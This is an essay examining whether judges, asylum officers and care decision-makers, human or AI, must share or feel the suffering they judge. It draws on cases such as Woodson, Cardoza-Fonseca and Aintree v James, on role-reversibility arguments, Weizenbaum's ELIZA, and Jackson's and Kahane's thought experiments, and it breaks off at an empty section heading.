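# Must those who judge fear, suffering and desire share or understand them?

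## The question, and what sentencing, asylum and elder care ask of a decision-maker

Some decisions depend on what another person feels or wants. A judge who chooses a sentence has to consider how severely it will affect the defendant. An asylum officer has to decide whether an applicant fears persecution and has good reason to. A relative or social worker who chooses a home for a man with dementia has to work out what he would want if he could still think it through. People have long left such decisions to judges, officials and family members, and they can now leave some to computer systems. Is it acceptable to leave them to a person or system that has no stake in human suffering or does not understand it?

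Three invented cases illustrate the question. In the first, a woman has pleaded guilty to carrying drugs for a dealer. She is the sole carer of her six-year-old son, and the judge may impose anything from a suspended sentence to two years in prison. In the second, a man seeking asylum describes, in a flat voice and without tears, how the police in his country tortured him. In the third, a woman of 84 with dementia wants to stay in her own house, though some evenings she sits in her kitchen and asks to go home. She has twice left the gas on, and her daughter would like her to move into a care home.

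### What "stake" and "understanding" can mean

Both words cover several things, and it is easy to argue for one of them and then draw a conclusion about another.

A *stake in the outcome* means standing to gain or lose from how this particular case is decided. *Shared exposure* means being liable to the same kind of fate or procedure as the person judged. *Lived experience* means having undergone the kind of suffering in question. A person can have any one of these without the other two. If a government paid its asylum officers a bonus for every refusal, an officer would have a stake in each outcome, although as the citizen of a safe country he runs no risk of deportation and may never have fled from anything. A juror at a burglary trial has shared exposure, because the same criminal law binds her and she could one day be a defendant, but she gains nothing from this verdict and has never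 been charged with a crime. A man whose parents fled across a border with him as a baby has lived experience of flight, though he remembers none of it. His new passport protects him from going through it again, and he has nothing to gain from another applicant's case.

"Understanding" divides in a similar way. *Predictive understanding* is the ability to tell, by any method, what someone feels, wants or will do. *Felt understanding* is knowing what an experience is like from having had it or something similar. *Concern* is being moved by another's suffering, as distinct from knowing about it. A statistician who has never lost anybody may predict from medical records which widowers will become depressed, and not be troubled by it. A judge who once spent three months in an isolation ward knows something of what confinement is like, even if she has never been in prison. She may still misjudge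 how a given prisoner will bear it, and her own recovery may have made her impatient with complaints. A toddler who cries because a stranger is crying is moved, but does not know what is wrong or what would help.

The man who fled as a baby is the most contrived of these examples, since lived experience normally brings felt understanding with it. The others are ordinary, and who is qualified to judge depends on which quality we require. If we require shared exposure, the juror qualifies and a foreign expert, however brilliant, does not. The statistician may be the best candidate if we require predictive understanding instead.

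### Discretion, delegation and the gaps in rules

A *discretionary judgement* is a decision that rules leave partly open, so whoever makes it must weigh the particular case. *Delegation* is giving another agent the authority to decide on one's behalf, with or without limits. Either can occur without the other. A clerk who must stamp every complete form has delegated authority but no discretion. Nobody has delegated anything to a woman who decides where she will live, yet she has plenty of discretion.

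When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), Congress had given the Attorney General discretion over granting asylum but not over withholding deportation. He had to withhold deportation from anyone who showed that persecution was more likely than not. Asylum carried broader benefits, including a route to permanent residence, but he could refuse it even to someone who met the definition of a refugee.

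Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, an adult can sign a lasting power of attorney giving someone else authority over her welfare or property for a time when she can no longer decide. The attorney must act in her best interests and follow any conditions she wrote in. He cannot refuse life-sustaining treatment for her unless she expressly allowed it, and he cannot appoint a substitute. She can revoke the power while she has the capacity to do so. He may well have a stake in the outcome, since attorneys are often relatives and relatives often inherit. The Act does not bar people with such a stake, but it limits the gifts an attorney can make from her property, including gifts to himself. She can appoint a trust corporation to manage her property, but her welfare attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over.

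Legislators in these fields have mostly not written rules that leave nothing open, and the usual explanation is that the cases vary so much. In a dispute over medical treatment, an English judge, Mr Justice Hedley, wrote that "the infinite variety of the human condition never ceases to surprise," and gave this as the reason why nobody could define a patient's best interests more precisely. The *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (1979), published by UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, likewise notes that attempts to define "persecution" had met with little success. An applicant may have suffered several lesser wrongs, such as discrimination at work and a general atmosphere of insecurity, which justify his fear only when taken together. In the agency's view, no general rule can settle which combinations are enough, because the answer depends on the place,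 its history and the person.

### Sentencing: *Woodson v. North Carolina*

American legislators did try to close the gap for murder, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) recounts the attempt. In 1791 every state made death the automatic sentence for certain crimes. Jurors objected almost from the start, and some refused to convict people who were plainly guilty. Pennsylvania responded in 1794 by limiting the automatic penalty to first-degree murder, but juries there and elsewhere kept refusing to convict. Starting with Tennessee in 1838, states gave juries a choice of sentence. North Carolina kept the automatic penalty for murder and rape until 1949, when a study commission reported that jurors "quite frequently" would not convict because they did not believe that the defendant, although guilty, should die.

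So discretion had moved from the sentence to the verdict, where jurors exercised it without guidance and no court could review it. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in *Woodson*, thought a few maverick jurors might account for the acquittals. Three of his colleagues answered that acquittal also required a unanimous jury, and that courts had regularly kept people with moral reservations about the death penalty off capital juries.

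The case reached the Court because North Carolina had gone back to mandatory death sentences. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the justices had ruled that a state could not let juries decide between life and death without any standards. North Carolina responded by taking that decision away from juries and making death the only sentence for first-degree murder. On the prosecution's own evidence, James Tyrone Woodson had been drinking heavily on the day of a shop robbery, and another man, Luby Waxton, hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Woodson sat in the car as a lookout, with a rifle, while Waxton and a third man went inside and Waxton shot the cashier dead. The third man pleaded guilty to lesser charges and went to prison. Woodson maintained that Waxton had coerced him and refused to plead guilty to any charge. The jury convicted him, and the statute required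 a death sentence.

Five justices voted to set the death sentences aside. Two of them, Brennan and Marshall, considered the death penalty unconstitutional in every case, so the reasoning about individual circumstances comes from the other three, Stewart, Powell and Stevens. They held that Americans had long ago rejected automatic death sentences, and that the statute merely "papered over" the problem of unguided juries. They also objected that it excluded the defendant's character, record and situation from consideration, leaving no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind".

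The ruling is narrower than that language. It rests on the premise that death differs in kind from any prison term, and the three justices added that outside capital cases, individual sentencing is generally enlightened policy rather than a constitutional duty. *Woodson* therefore gives the mother of the six-year-old no constitutional right to have the judge consider her son. It does treat a procedure for imposing death as defective if the sentencer cannot take human frailty into account. The justices did not require the sentencer to feel compassion or to have been frail himself. On their reasoning, a sentencer who hears the evidence and gives it proper weight has met the constitutional requirement.

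Their phrase "compassionate or mitigating" also combines two different ideas. Coercion, for example, is mitigating because it makes the defendant less to blame. *Mercy* is treating someone more leniently than justice requires, out of regard for their situation. The boy does not make his mother less guilty. If the judge keeps her out of prison for his sake, that might be mercy to her or simply justice to him, and people who agree on every fact of the case can disagree about which.

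### Asylum: the well-founded fear test

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone who is outside their own country because of a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" over their race, religion, nationality, political opinions or membership of a particular social group. UNHCR reads this phrase as having a subjective and an objective element. The subjective element is fear, which is a state of mind, so the examiner has to assess what the applicant feels. The objective element is "well-founded", which means that the applicant's actual situation must support the fear. USCIS, the US federal immigration agency, teaches asylum officers to distinguish the two elements in its training module *Well-Founded Fear* (2023), which tests them with observed exercises and a multiple-choice exam.

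*Cardoza-Fonseca* settled how much objective support American law requires. The applicant was a 38-year-old Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his political activities. She had not been active herself, but she expected the Sandinista government to interrogate her about him if she went back. An immigration judge turned her down because she had not shown a "clear probability" of persecution. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had applied the wrong test. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the word "fear" makes eligibility depend to some extent on the applicant's subjective mental state, and that a person can have a well-founded fear of something that will probably not happen. He took an example from the refugee-law scholar A. Grahl-Madsen, in which a state kills every tenth man or sends him to a remote labour camp. Anyone who has escaped from that state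 has a well-founded fear of returning. A 10 per cent chance of being shot or tortured can therefore be enough.

Assessing the two elements takes different abilities. A diligent examiner can assess much of the objective element by reading about the country. For the subjective one she has to judge a person's state of mind, and UNHCR gives several reasons why that is hard. People react differently to identical conditions. Only some have convictions so strong that suppressing them would make life intolerable, and people may flee on impulse or after months of planning. Refugees rarely use the words "fear of persecution". Someone who learned to fear the authorities at home may be afraid to speak freely to officials anywhere. UNHCR therefore wants examiners who understand an applicant's particular difficulties and can gain his confidence. If his account is credible but he cannot prove all of it,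 they should normally give him the benefit of the doubt. They should decide "in a spirit of justice and understanding", and not let a personal opinion that he is undeserving affect the result.

If the police tortured the man with the flat voice for his politics, the examiner may assume that his fear is well-founded, since the Handbook treats past persecution as normally sufficient. Her decision then depends almost entirely on whether she believes him, and very little on whether she can feel what he fears. His voice may mislead her if she expects a tortured man to weep. Knowing that people react differently should make her cautious, but it doesn't give her a way to tell whether a flat voice is truthful or rehearsed. If he shows signs of mental disturbance, she should get a medical report where she can, ask him for less proof, and possibly rely more on the objective circumstances. Some refugee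 lawyers would drop the subjective element for every applicant, as *The Michigan Guidelines on Well-Founded Fear* recommend.

### Elder care: best interests and *Aintree v James*

Before anyone can decide for the 84-year-old woman, someone must establish that she cannot decide for herself. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* assumes that she can. Her age, her diagnosis and her daughter's view that the choice is unwise are not enough to rebut that assumption. She lacks capacity only if dementia leaves her unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a decision.

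If she cannot, whoever decides must act in her best interests, and section 4 of the Act sets out how. The decision-maker must encourage her to take part as far as she can. He must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her, and anything else she would be likely to take into account. Where practicable, he must consult the people who care for her or take an interest in her welfare. NICE's *Quality statement 4*, from the body that sets standards for health and social care in England, describes how to do this in practice, by reading her care plans and asking family, carers and advocates what she wanted and valued.

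The leading case on the test is *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the first under the Act to reach the UK Supreme Court. David James, a musician in his late sixties, had spent about seven months in critical care, dependent on a ventilator. The hospital asked for a declaration that doctors could withhold three treatments, including cardiopulmonary resuscitation, if he got worse. His doctors all thought the treatments would not be in his best interests. His family replied that he had pulled through every infection so far and that he enjoyed their visits. The trial judge sided with the family. Mr James then deteriorated sharply, the Court of Appeal granted the declaration, and he died ten days later. His widow appealed to the Supreme Court on the question of principle. It decided that the trial judge had understood the law correctly, but that the Court of Appeal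 had reached the right result on the newer medical evidence.

Lady Hale, writing for all five justices, held that decision-makers have to imagine themselves "in the place of the individual patient" and consider how he regards the treatment, or how he would probably regard it. She disagreed with the Court of Appeal judges insofar as they had asked what a reasonable patient would want, because the purpose of the test is to consider things from this patient's point of view. If he would regard his life as worthwhile, it is not for others to say that it is not worth living.

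The case also shows how the exercise can go wrong. An independent specialist wrote in his first report that even the existing treatment was inappropriate, because Mr James would never function as a musician again. He was guessing at what made Mr James's life worth living, and he later withdrew that opinion. Observers, including the specialist, had recorded Mr James kissing his wife, smiling as he turned the pages of a newspaper and apparently enjoying videos on his son's phone. The judge gave the specialist's opinion no additional weight, but gave a good deal of weight to Mr James's family life, which he described as "of the closest and most meaningful kind".

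Lady Hale was clear that a decision-maker who takes the patient's place need not follow his wishes, just as the wishes of a patient with full capacity need not prevail. The test is still the patient's best interests, with a strong element of what lawyers call substituted judgement, or deciding as the patient himself would have decided. The law also says that someone who decides about life-sustaining treatment must not be acting from a desire to bring about the patient's death, and the official code of practice applies this even when the desire comes from compassion.

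Read literally, the instruction to ask what the patient's attitude would be calls for predictive understanding. The justices did not have to decide whether anyone can reach it without felt understanding, or would try to without concern. The case of the 84-year-old woman shows why that is a real question. What she told her daughter over the years about never leaving the house is evidence of her past wishes. Her request in the kitchen to go home is evidence of what she feels now, and somebody has to interpret it. She may be asking for the house she grew up in, or she may only want to stop feeling lost.

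### Six positions

People who have argued about such decisions take six main positions. Some hold that nobody should judge a person whose fate they could not share. Some hold that only a being that can feel is able to understand suffering, and others that understanding is not enough, because judging well requires caring about the person. A fourth group disagrees with all of these, holding that stake and feeling distort judgement and that a good judge avoids both. A fifth considers only results, so that whoever or whatever would decide the mother's sentence or the torture claim best should decide it, regardless of what he or it may feel. The sixth position is that the defendant, the applicant and the old woman each have a claim to a decision by a human being, even if something else would have decided better.

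## The argument that a judge must be open to the same fate

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judges with an argument meant to hold even if machines were more accurate and more consistent than any human judge. They base it on *role-reversibility*, the requirement that the person who judges and the person who faces judgement could each have been in the other's place. A more common defence is that human judges catch errors, sometimes disastrous ones, that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson find this plausible for now but expect it to weaken as the technology improves.

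### Judgement as self-rule

In a democracy, the people who must obey the law also collectively make it, and this is a large part of what entitles the state to punish them for breaking it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson extend this idea from making laws to applying them. They write that citizens are collectively responsible for judgement too, so they do not wait in awe for an oracle to pronounce it.

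They conclude from this that those who judge should be vulnerable to the processes and effects of judgement, and that those who face judgement should be capable of exercising it. In a criminal trial the processes include arrest, months of waiting and cross-examination, and the effects include prison and a criminal record. If both requirements hold, a juror can honestly tell the defendant that the verdict applies "constraints that we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that this time he is the one who must answer to them. The defendant can regard the trial as something that citizens like him carry out, even though others are doing it this time. The community is then imposing the judgement on itself. If a machine were the judge, neither of these thoughts would be true, because nobody will put the machine on trial and the defendant could never have had its job.

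Brennan-Marquez and Henderson compare a judge who can never be judged in turn to a monarch, or to a high caste that judges everybody else. Even if the monarch were wise, heard the evidence patiently and reached more accurate verdicts than a jury, his subjects would still have reason to complain that he judges them when none of them could ever judge him.

The comparison fits a king better than a machine. The professors present role-reversibility as an account of democratic equality, and a caste system offends us largely because some people rank above others. A machine that judged every citizen by the same rules would not rank any citizen above the rest, unless its makers became a higher caste. Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar who reviewed a draft of the article for the online journal Jotwell in 2019, imagines a defendant wondering who programmed the judge, what they were paid and whether they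 understood the laws they were coding. These are good questions about hidden power, but programmers can face trial like anyone else. Someone who minds only the ranking might therefore prefer the machine. Someone who objects to it on the professors' grounds must also care about self-rule and think that citizens lose some of it when they stop judging each other.

Their paradigm case is the criminal jury. Jurors hold no office and go home after one trial. A woman who has just convicted a man of burglary knows that twelve other people could one day try her, and the man may have served on a jury himself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that this role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they don't claim that anyone invented juries for this reason. They think a jury is valuable whether or not jurors have a better sense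 of right and wrong than judges do. Even when a judge would have reached the same verdict, they argue, a jury makes the legal system acknowledge the human toll of judging and turns the trial into a democratic act.

American history supports the argument less than one might hope. The jurors who acquitted guilty people to spare them an automatic death sentence treated the law as partly their own, but few of them can have expected to face a murder charge. Pity would explain the acquittals at least as well as shared exposure to the penalty.

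### Robot judges and robot defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson deny that being human matters in itself. In the draft that Pasquale quotes, jurors respond to the act of judgement "as humans, not as officials", but in the published article they respond as citizens. A non-human could be a judge if it were also open to judgement. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They address this remark to "the sci-fi enthusiasts among us", so it is partly a joke, but it commits them to accepting a machine as a judge under some conditions.

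Pasquale sets a demanding standard for how much like us a robot would have to be before it could be a defendant in the relevant sense. He objects to a robot judge because it "cannot experience punishment the way that a human being would", and he wants people to plead their case before someone who knows viscerally what a prison stay or the loss of benefits is like. A robot in a cell might look remorseful, but in his view it would only be simulating remorse.

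That is his reading, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not say it. They ask whether the judge could also be judged, whereas he asks whether the judge can feel what judgement does to people. One can be true without the other. For example, a foreign ambassador may imagine prison as vividly as anyone, yet diplomatic immunity keeps the local courts from sending her there.

Purely legal vulnerability would be too easy to create, however. A parliament could pass a law tomorrow making robots liable to fines. Prosecutors have long charged companies, and a large enough fine can ruin one, yet hardly anyone would let a company judge another company for that reason. This is partly because companies act only through people, and partly because a fine hurts a company only by hurting its owners, staff or customers. A robot defendant would need something of its own to lose. It might have that without feeling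 anything, if it had long-term aims that a court could stop it from pursuing. People who think this would be enough can accept a robot judge sooner than Pasquale can.

Other writers focus on whether the judge belongs to the community. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that judges' authority comes from their role in building and affirming the norms of the community they serve, and that AI lacks this authority because it cannot be a member of any human community. Membership in a community and exposure to its laws usually go together, but a tourist is subject to the criminal law without belonging to the society that made it.

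In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, the legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) rejects the idea that only members of a community can judge it. He points to colonial courts, whose judges did not belong to the communities they presided over. He is not convinced that we should require membership of human judges either. The example shows that outsiders can judge, but hardly that they should. A defender of role-reversibility would welcome it, since colonial judges are about as close as modern history comes to the high caste.

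### Is role-reversibility only a means?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson maintain that role-reversibility has intrinsic value, which would remain "even assuming role-reversibility will not improve the accuracy of decision-making". In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call it a "deontic reason" to keep some judgement human, meaning a reason that does not depend on better results. They add that it facilitates mercy, which they think nobody can automate. They accept that other values can outweigh role-reversibility, but they do not say exactly which decisions need it, so a reader who agrees with them about murder trials may still be unsure about parking fines.

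Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, disputes the connection between the requirement and democracy. He argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that democratic government needs it while judges are human. AI judges might let a society achieve the same ends in another way, and the requirement may then no longer be necessary. He recommends checking whether other ideals are still necessary when a disruptive technology arrives, because a formal requirement may have served its purpose only under the old circumstances.

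Suppose a country made everyone who designs a railway bridge stand under it while the first train crossed. The rule would make designers careful. If a program later did the calculations and its bridges never fell, nobody would miss the rule or look for a way to expose the program to a similar risk.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue, in part, that decision-makers need role-reversibility, or exposure to the same kind of judgment, to take the process seriously and respect its gravity for the people it affects. But a program does not rush a case out of boredom or impatience. If its designers can make it give every defendant's circumstances full attention, they have achieved by other means much of what shared exposure does for human judges.

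The claim that role-reversibility has intrinsic value is harder to refute. If a program could predict every citizen's vote, a country could skip the election and install the winner. The same party would govern with the same policies, but most people would still think the citizens had lost something, because they would no longer be choosing their government. If judging is like voting, something would be lost with AI judges even if they achieved every end that role-reversibility serves. Ebrahimi Afrouzi has to show that judging is instead like standing under the bridge, which is valuable only for its effects. Showing that role-reversibility serves other ends is not enough, since a thing can be useful and also valuable in itself.

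A supporter of his could answer that self-rule is one of the ends, and that AI judges need not threaten it. Citizens could vote to appoint them, write the laws they apply and keep the power to dismiss them. Citizens could then still say that a sentence applied constraints they had imposed on themselves, though not that they had done the judging. But where career judges decide all trials, most citizens never do the judging anyway. They authorise it from a distance, much as they would authorise the machine. The intrinsic value that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend survives the objection, but replacing juries with AI would lose far more of it than replacing career judges would.

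Not every intuition against machine judges supports role-reversibility. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks machine judges would be objectionable even if nobody could tell their decisions from a human judge's, but for a reason unrelated to role-reversibility. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, purely from patterns in other texts. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain strings of characters tend to appear in certain places. That offers no justification for the order, so Tom can reasonably dismiss it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that all AI judges decide by correlation, as the monster does, and that the persuasive opinion they print is not the real basis of the decision. A person who mechanically applies a rule passes his test, whether or not the rule could ever apply to her, because a rule is at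 least the right kind of reason.

The two explanations differ on juries. A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that this is a powerful objection to his view, perhaps the only one he still needs to worry about. He sketches several replies, such as that each juror has reasons for her vote even if the verdict states none. If these replies fail, he would consider limiting his case to trials without juries. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, by contrast, see the jury as the best example of their view.

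### Dementia, sentencing and asylum

The people deciding for the 84-year-old woman could one day be in her position, but she could not now take theirs, so the case is only partly role-reversible. Her daughter, the social worker and any judge who hears the dispute can all grow old and develop dementia, and somebody will then have to decide where they live. Most people can imagine this happening to them more easily than being prosecuted. But if dementia has left the woman unable to make this decision for herself, she can hardly make it for another person, so she does not meet the requirement that those who face judgement be capable of exercising it.

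One can repair the argument by looking at her whole life. Perhaps thirty years ago she chose a care home for her own mother. But this doesn't help a man who has had a severe intellectual disability since birth. He was never able to decide for anybody else, and it would be perverse to conclude that it matters less who decides for him.

English law comes close to what role-reversibility would require. A corporation cannot be the woman's welfare attorney, so that power stays with people who can get dementia themselves, although the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not give this as its reason. Someone who thinks that welfare decisions require felt understanding or concern would also exclude corporations.

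The judge who sentences the mother could be prosecuted like anyone else if he carried drugs for a dealer. But if he has a good salary, a wife who could look after their children and no dealers among his acquaintances, he is very unlikely to end up in her position. Race can make it even less likely, if the police search people who look like her and wave him through. A jury cannot make up for this difference, because she pleaded guilty and the judge alone will choose her sentence.

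Much depends on what it means to say that a judge "could have been" in the place of the person he judges. If it means only that no law exempts him, he qualifies, but so would a robot that parliament had made liable on paper. He may also never have the "there but for the grace of God" thought that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson associate with role-reversible judgement. If there must be a real chance of his being in that position, many human judges would not qualify.

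The professors accept that their principle also counts against some human judging. A sheltered judge still differs from a machine, because he may fall ill, lose his money or see his son arrested, and nothing comparable can happen to a sentencing program. But applied consistently, the argument is as much a case for changing who becomes a judge, or for seating ordinary citizens beside the judge at sentencing, as it is against machines.

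Even juries fall short of the ideal that the person being judged could have been the judge. American federal courts can try a permanent resident but will not let him serve as a juror. They also exclude most people with a felony conviction, so a defendant who loses his case may no longer be eligible to serve.

Asylum is the hardest case for the argument. The official who interviews the man with the flat voice will never go through her own country's asylum procedure, because she is a citizen and it exists only for foreigners. She is no more exposed to it than a machine doing her job would be. The man had no vote on the law she is applying, and he cannot regard her work as something he and his fellow citizens do together. Neither of them can say to the other what the juror and the defendant could.

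A war or a coup could make the judge a refugee in another country, where officials might apply the same Refugee Convention definition to her, and it may do her good to remember this. But she would then face that country's procedure, and the possibility gives the man whose claim she decides no part in making her own country's law. Hiring former refugees would not solve the problem either, because their new passports protect them too.

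A defender of role-reversibility can say that it applies only among citizens, because only they rule themselves together. An asylum seeker then cannot object on this ground to a machine hearing his claim, although he may have more to lose than most criminal defendants. She can instead say that it applies to everyone over whom a state has power. Every country that lets its own citizens decide asylum claims then already violates it, and replacing those officials with machines would not end the violation.

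## The argument that suffering is understood only by those who can feel

Pasquale objects that a robot judge could not experience punishment as we do. This objection does not depend on citizenship, so an asylum seeker could raise it as well as a defendant. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a similar objection in the 1970s, after seeing how people treated a program he had written.

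### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

The program was ELIZA, which from the mid-1960s held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who let clients do most of the talking. *The Limits of Computation* describes how the program looked for keywords in what the user typed and applied a rule attached to one of them. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because a person who says "everybody" is very often thinking of someone in particular, so DOCTOR might ask who. Nothing in the program represented what the words meant. Even so, according to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), some of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked for privacy to share intimate secrets with it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby seriously imagined such programs taking over part of a psychiatrist's work.

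Weizenbaum answered this enthusiasm in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some might be correct. But in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he wrote that nobody ought to give them these tasks, because they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

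Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence, however great, would always be alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. People acquire their intelligence by growing up in a human body among other people, and they know some things only because they have such a body. A computer would have to learn about the world in some other way. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had taken him to mean that computers were too stupid, and said so in a hostile review. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain.

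Years later he gave an example in a conversation that Pörksen published as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. A young man feels a hand on his shoulder. If he is sitting in a library after a fight with his girlfriend, the hand may be hers, and she may have forgiven him. If he is in a station waiting room and the police are looking for him, he may be about to be arrested. Someone who knows only about the pressure on his shoulder does not know what has happened to him. The example is good, but it does not prove that the listener needs a similar past, because most people have never been wanted by the police and still follow the second story as easily as the first.

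Weizenbaum also had an objection that would apply even if a computer understood its patients perfectly. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomies also "cure" some disorders, and asked what harm they did. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. He compared them with surgeons, many of whom, he said, come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects after years of cutting and sewing. This comparison also complicates his other argument, because surgeons have human bodies and had human childhoods, yet by his account many still stop seeing their patients as people.

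Weizenbaum wanted scientists to leave some research alone. According to Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, Weizenbaum proposed two tests for such research, asking whether the very idea ought to disgust any civilised person and whether the work would have irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. Weizenbaum thought automatic speech recognition would have such side effects. Downes finds this the weaker part of Weizenbaum's case, and neither test explains what would be wrong with a computer judge in particular.

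In *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), a colleague from East Berlin, recalls Weizenbaum's view that a therapist has to understand the client's specific situation, and that a computer cannot do so because it has no feelings. Weizenbaum asserted this connection between feeling and understanding more than he argued for it, but philosophers have since supplied an argument.

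### Mary's room and the first pain

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black and white room, studying the world through a black and white monitor. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something, and he concluded that some facts are not physical.

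Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or of what there is reason to do. For example, a doctor born unable to feel pain might study it all her life, then be cured by a new treatment and burn her hand on a pan. She already knew which nerves would fire and that people scream, but she seems to discover that the pain is bad. Kahane directed the argument at internalist theories of practical reason, which hold that a person's reasons depend on what she already wants or cares about. If the burn gives the doctor a reason that she could not have found by examining her existing desires, internalists must explain how she came to have it.

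Someone who wants to use the case against unfeeling judges needs a longer argument:

1. To decide some cases well, a judge has to know that the suffering at stake is bad, and roughly how bad.
2. Only someone who has felt suffering, or something enough like it, can know this.
3. A being that cannot feel has never felt anything of the kind.
4. So a being that cannot feel lacks knowledge that those decisions require.

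Nothing in the argument mentions machines. It would exclude the doctor before her cure, and it excludes computers only if they do not feel.

How much a judge needs to know about the badness of suffering varies with the decision. The asylum officer needs to know little, since her decision depends mostly on whether she believes the man with the flat voice. The judge who sentences the mother needs to know much more, because he must weigh what six months apart would do to her and her son against the reasons for punishing her. Knowing that separation is bad in general is not enough. Similarly, under Lady Hale's test, whoever chooses the care home in the dementia case should have some idea of what it is like to wake in a strange room and not know why one is there.

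### Davis on artificial wisdom

Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on pain. He assumes that AI will one day describe the law, predict how courts will apply it and argue cases far better than any lawyer. He then offers the beginnings of an argument that legal practice needs moral judgement, which needs a first-person perspective, which AI may be unable to have.

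The claim about legal practice is the best supported, because philosophers who disagree about the nature of law mostly agree on it. Ronald Dworkin thought a judge must ask both how well an interpretation fits the existing sources and how morally attractive it is. Strict legal positivists hold that what the law says is purely a matter of social fact. But Davis points out that even they accept that applying the law may require a judge to make a moral judgement, for example when deciding whether a contract is unconscionable.

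Davis requires a first-person perspective because he thinks values need somebody to hold them. He quotes the philosopher John Searle, who holds that things can be important only to a conscious being. People have to give a machine its values, either as general principles or as examples of right decisions from which it extracts a pattern. Either way, it works from human perceptions of morality and has none of its own. If the people were confused or selfish, the machine will repeat their mistakes. When circumstances or values change, somebody has to supply new judgements.

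A newly appointed judge is in much the same position at first. She got her principles from her parents and teachers, and her examples from old cases. If Davis is right, she differs from the machine because she can look at an old decision and see for herself that it was cruel. But a program could compare that decision with all the principles people have given it and report that the decision conflicts with most of them. Davis would say that people still have to provide the principles and the rules for settling conflicts. That may not matter much in sentencing, since nobody wants a judge, human or otherwise, to choose the ultimate aims of punishment. But it is a problem when the aims conflict and the statute does not rank them, as in the mother's case, where deterrence and her son's welfare support opposite decisions.

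The first-person perspective is also a weaker requirement than the ability to suffer. The doctor had it before her cure, because she was conscious, she had friends and ambitions, and things mattered to her. On Davis's argument she could have been a judge, but an argument built on Kahane's case would have disqualified her until she burned her hand. Most people would probably agree with Davis about her, which suggests that never having felt one important kind of suffering does not by itself make someone unfit to judge it.

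Davis's case that AI cannot have a first-person perspective is more tentative. He observes that computers seem fully explicable in material terms, and that science has not yet explained consciousness in those terms. He also discusses Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following English instructions for matching shapes. His answers fool native speakers, though he understands none of the Chinese. But brains are material too, and they somehow produce consciousness, so being material cannot prevent it. Searle argued that passing for conscious does not prove a computer is conscious, but he did not deny that a computer could become conscious.

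### What the first pain teaches

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow gave a well-known answer to Jackson. They argued that when Mary sees the tomato, she gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but learns no new fact. If pain is like this, a judge who cannot feel lacks a skill, and other skills can sometimes substitute for it, just as a colour-blind greengrocer can pick out ripe tomatoes by squeezing them.

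This answer suits colour better than pain. Before her burn, the doctor could only record that people go to great lengths to avoid being burned. Afterwards she can explain why, and knowing why people do something is more like knowing a fact than having a knack. Other philosophers take a middle course and say that she becomes acquainted with pain, as a traveller becomes acquainted with a city he has read about for years. He may have nothing to report that wasn't in the guidebooks, yet he knows the city in a new way. If this is what happens to the doctor, no one could have given her the knowledge in words. It is less clear what it would add to her reasoning as a judge, if she could already make every statement she might put into a judgment.

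Even if a doctor learns a fact when she first feels pain, it may not be the fact that pain is bad. In the 1940s surgeons performed lobotomies on ten dying patients with intractable pain. Afterwards all of them said that some pain was there when they thought about it, but that they were indifferent to it. If the doctor's first pain had been like theirs, she would have learned what the sensation is like but not why anyone minds it. *Pain, dislike and experience* (Kahane, 2009) argues that even if pain that nobody dislikes is not bad in itself, ordinary pain may still be bad because of how it feels, and not only because people dislike it.

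Whether a judge must have suffered depends partly on why pain is bad. If it is bad because of how it feels, a judge who has never felt pain has to take its badness on trust. If it is bad because people hate it, she needs to know how much this defendant would hate prison. She can learn that without having suffered herself, by asking him, looking at how he coped on remand, or reading what other prisoners have said.

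### Testimony, similar experience and imagination

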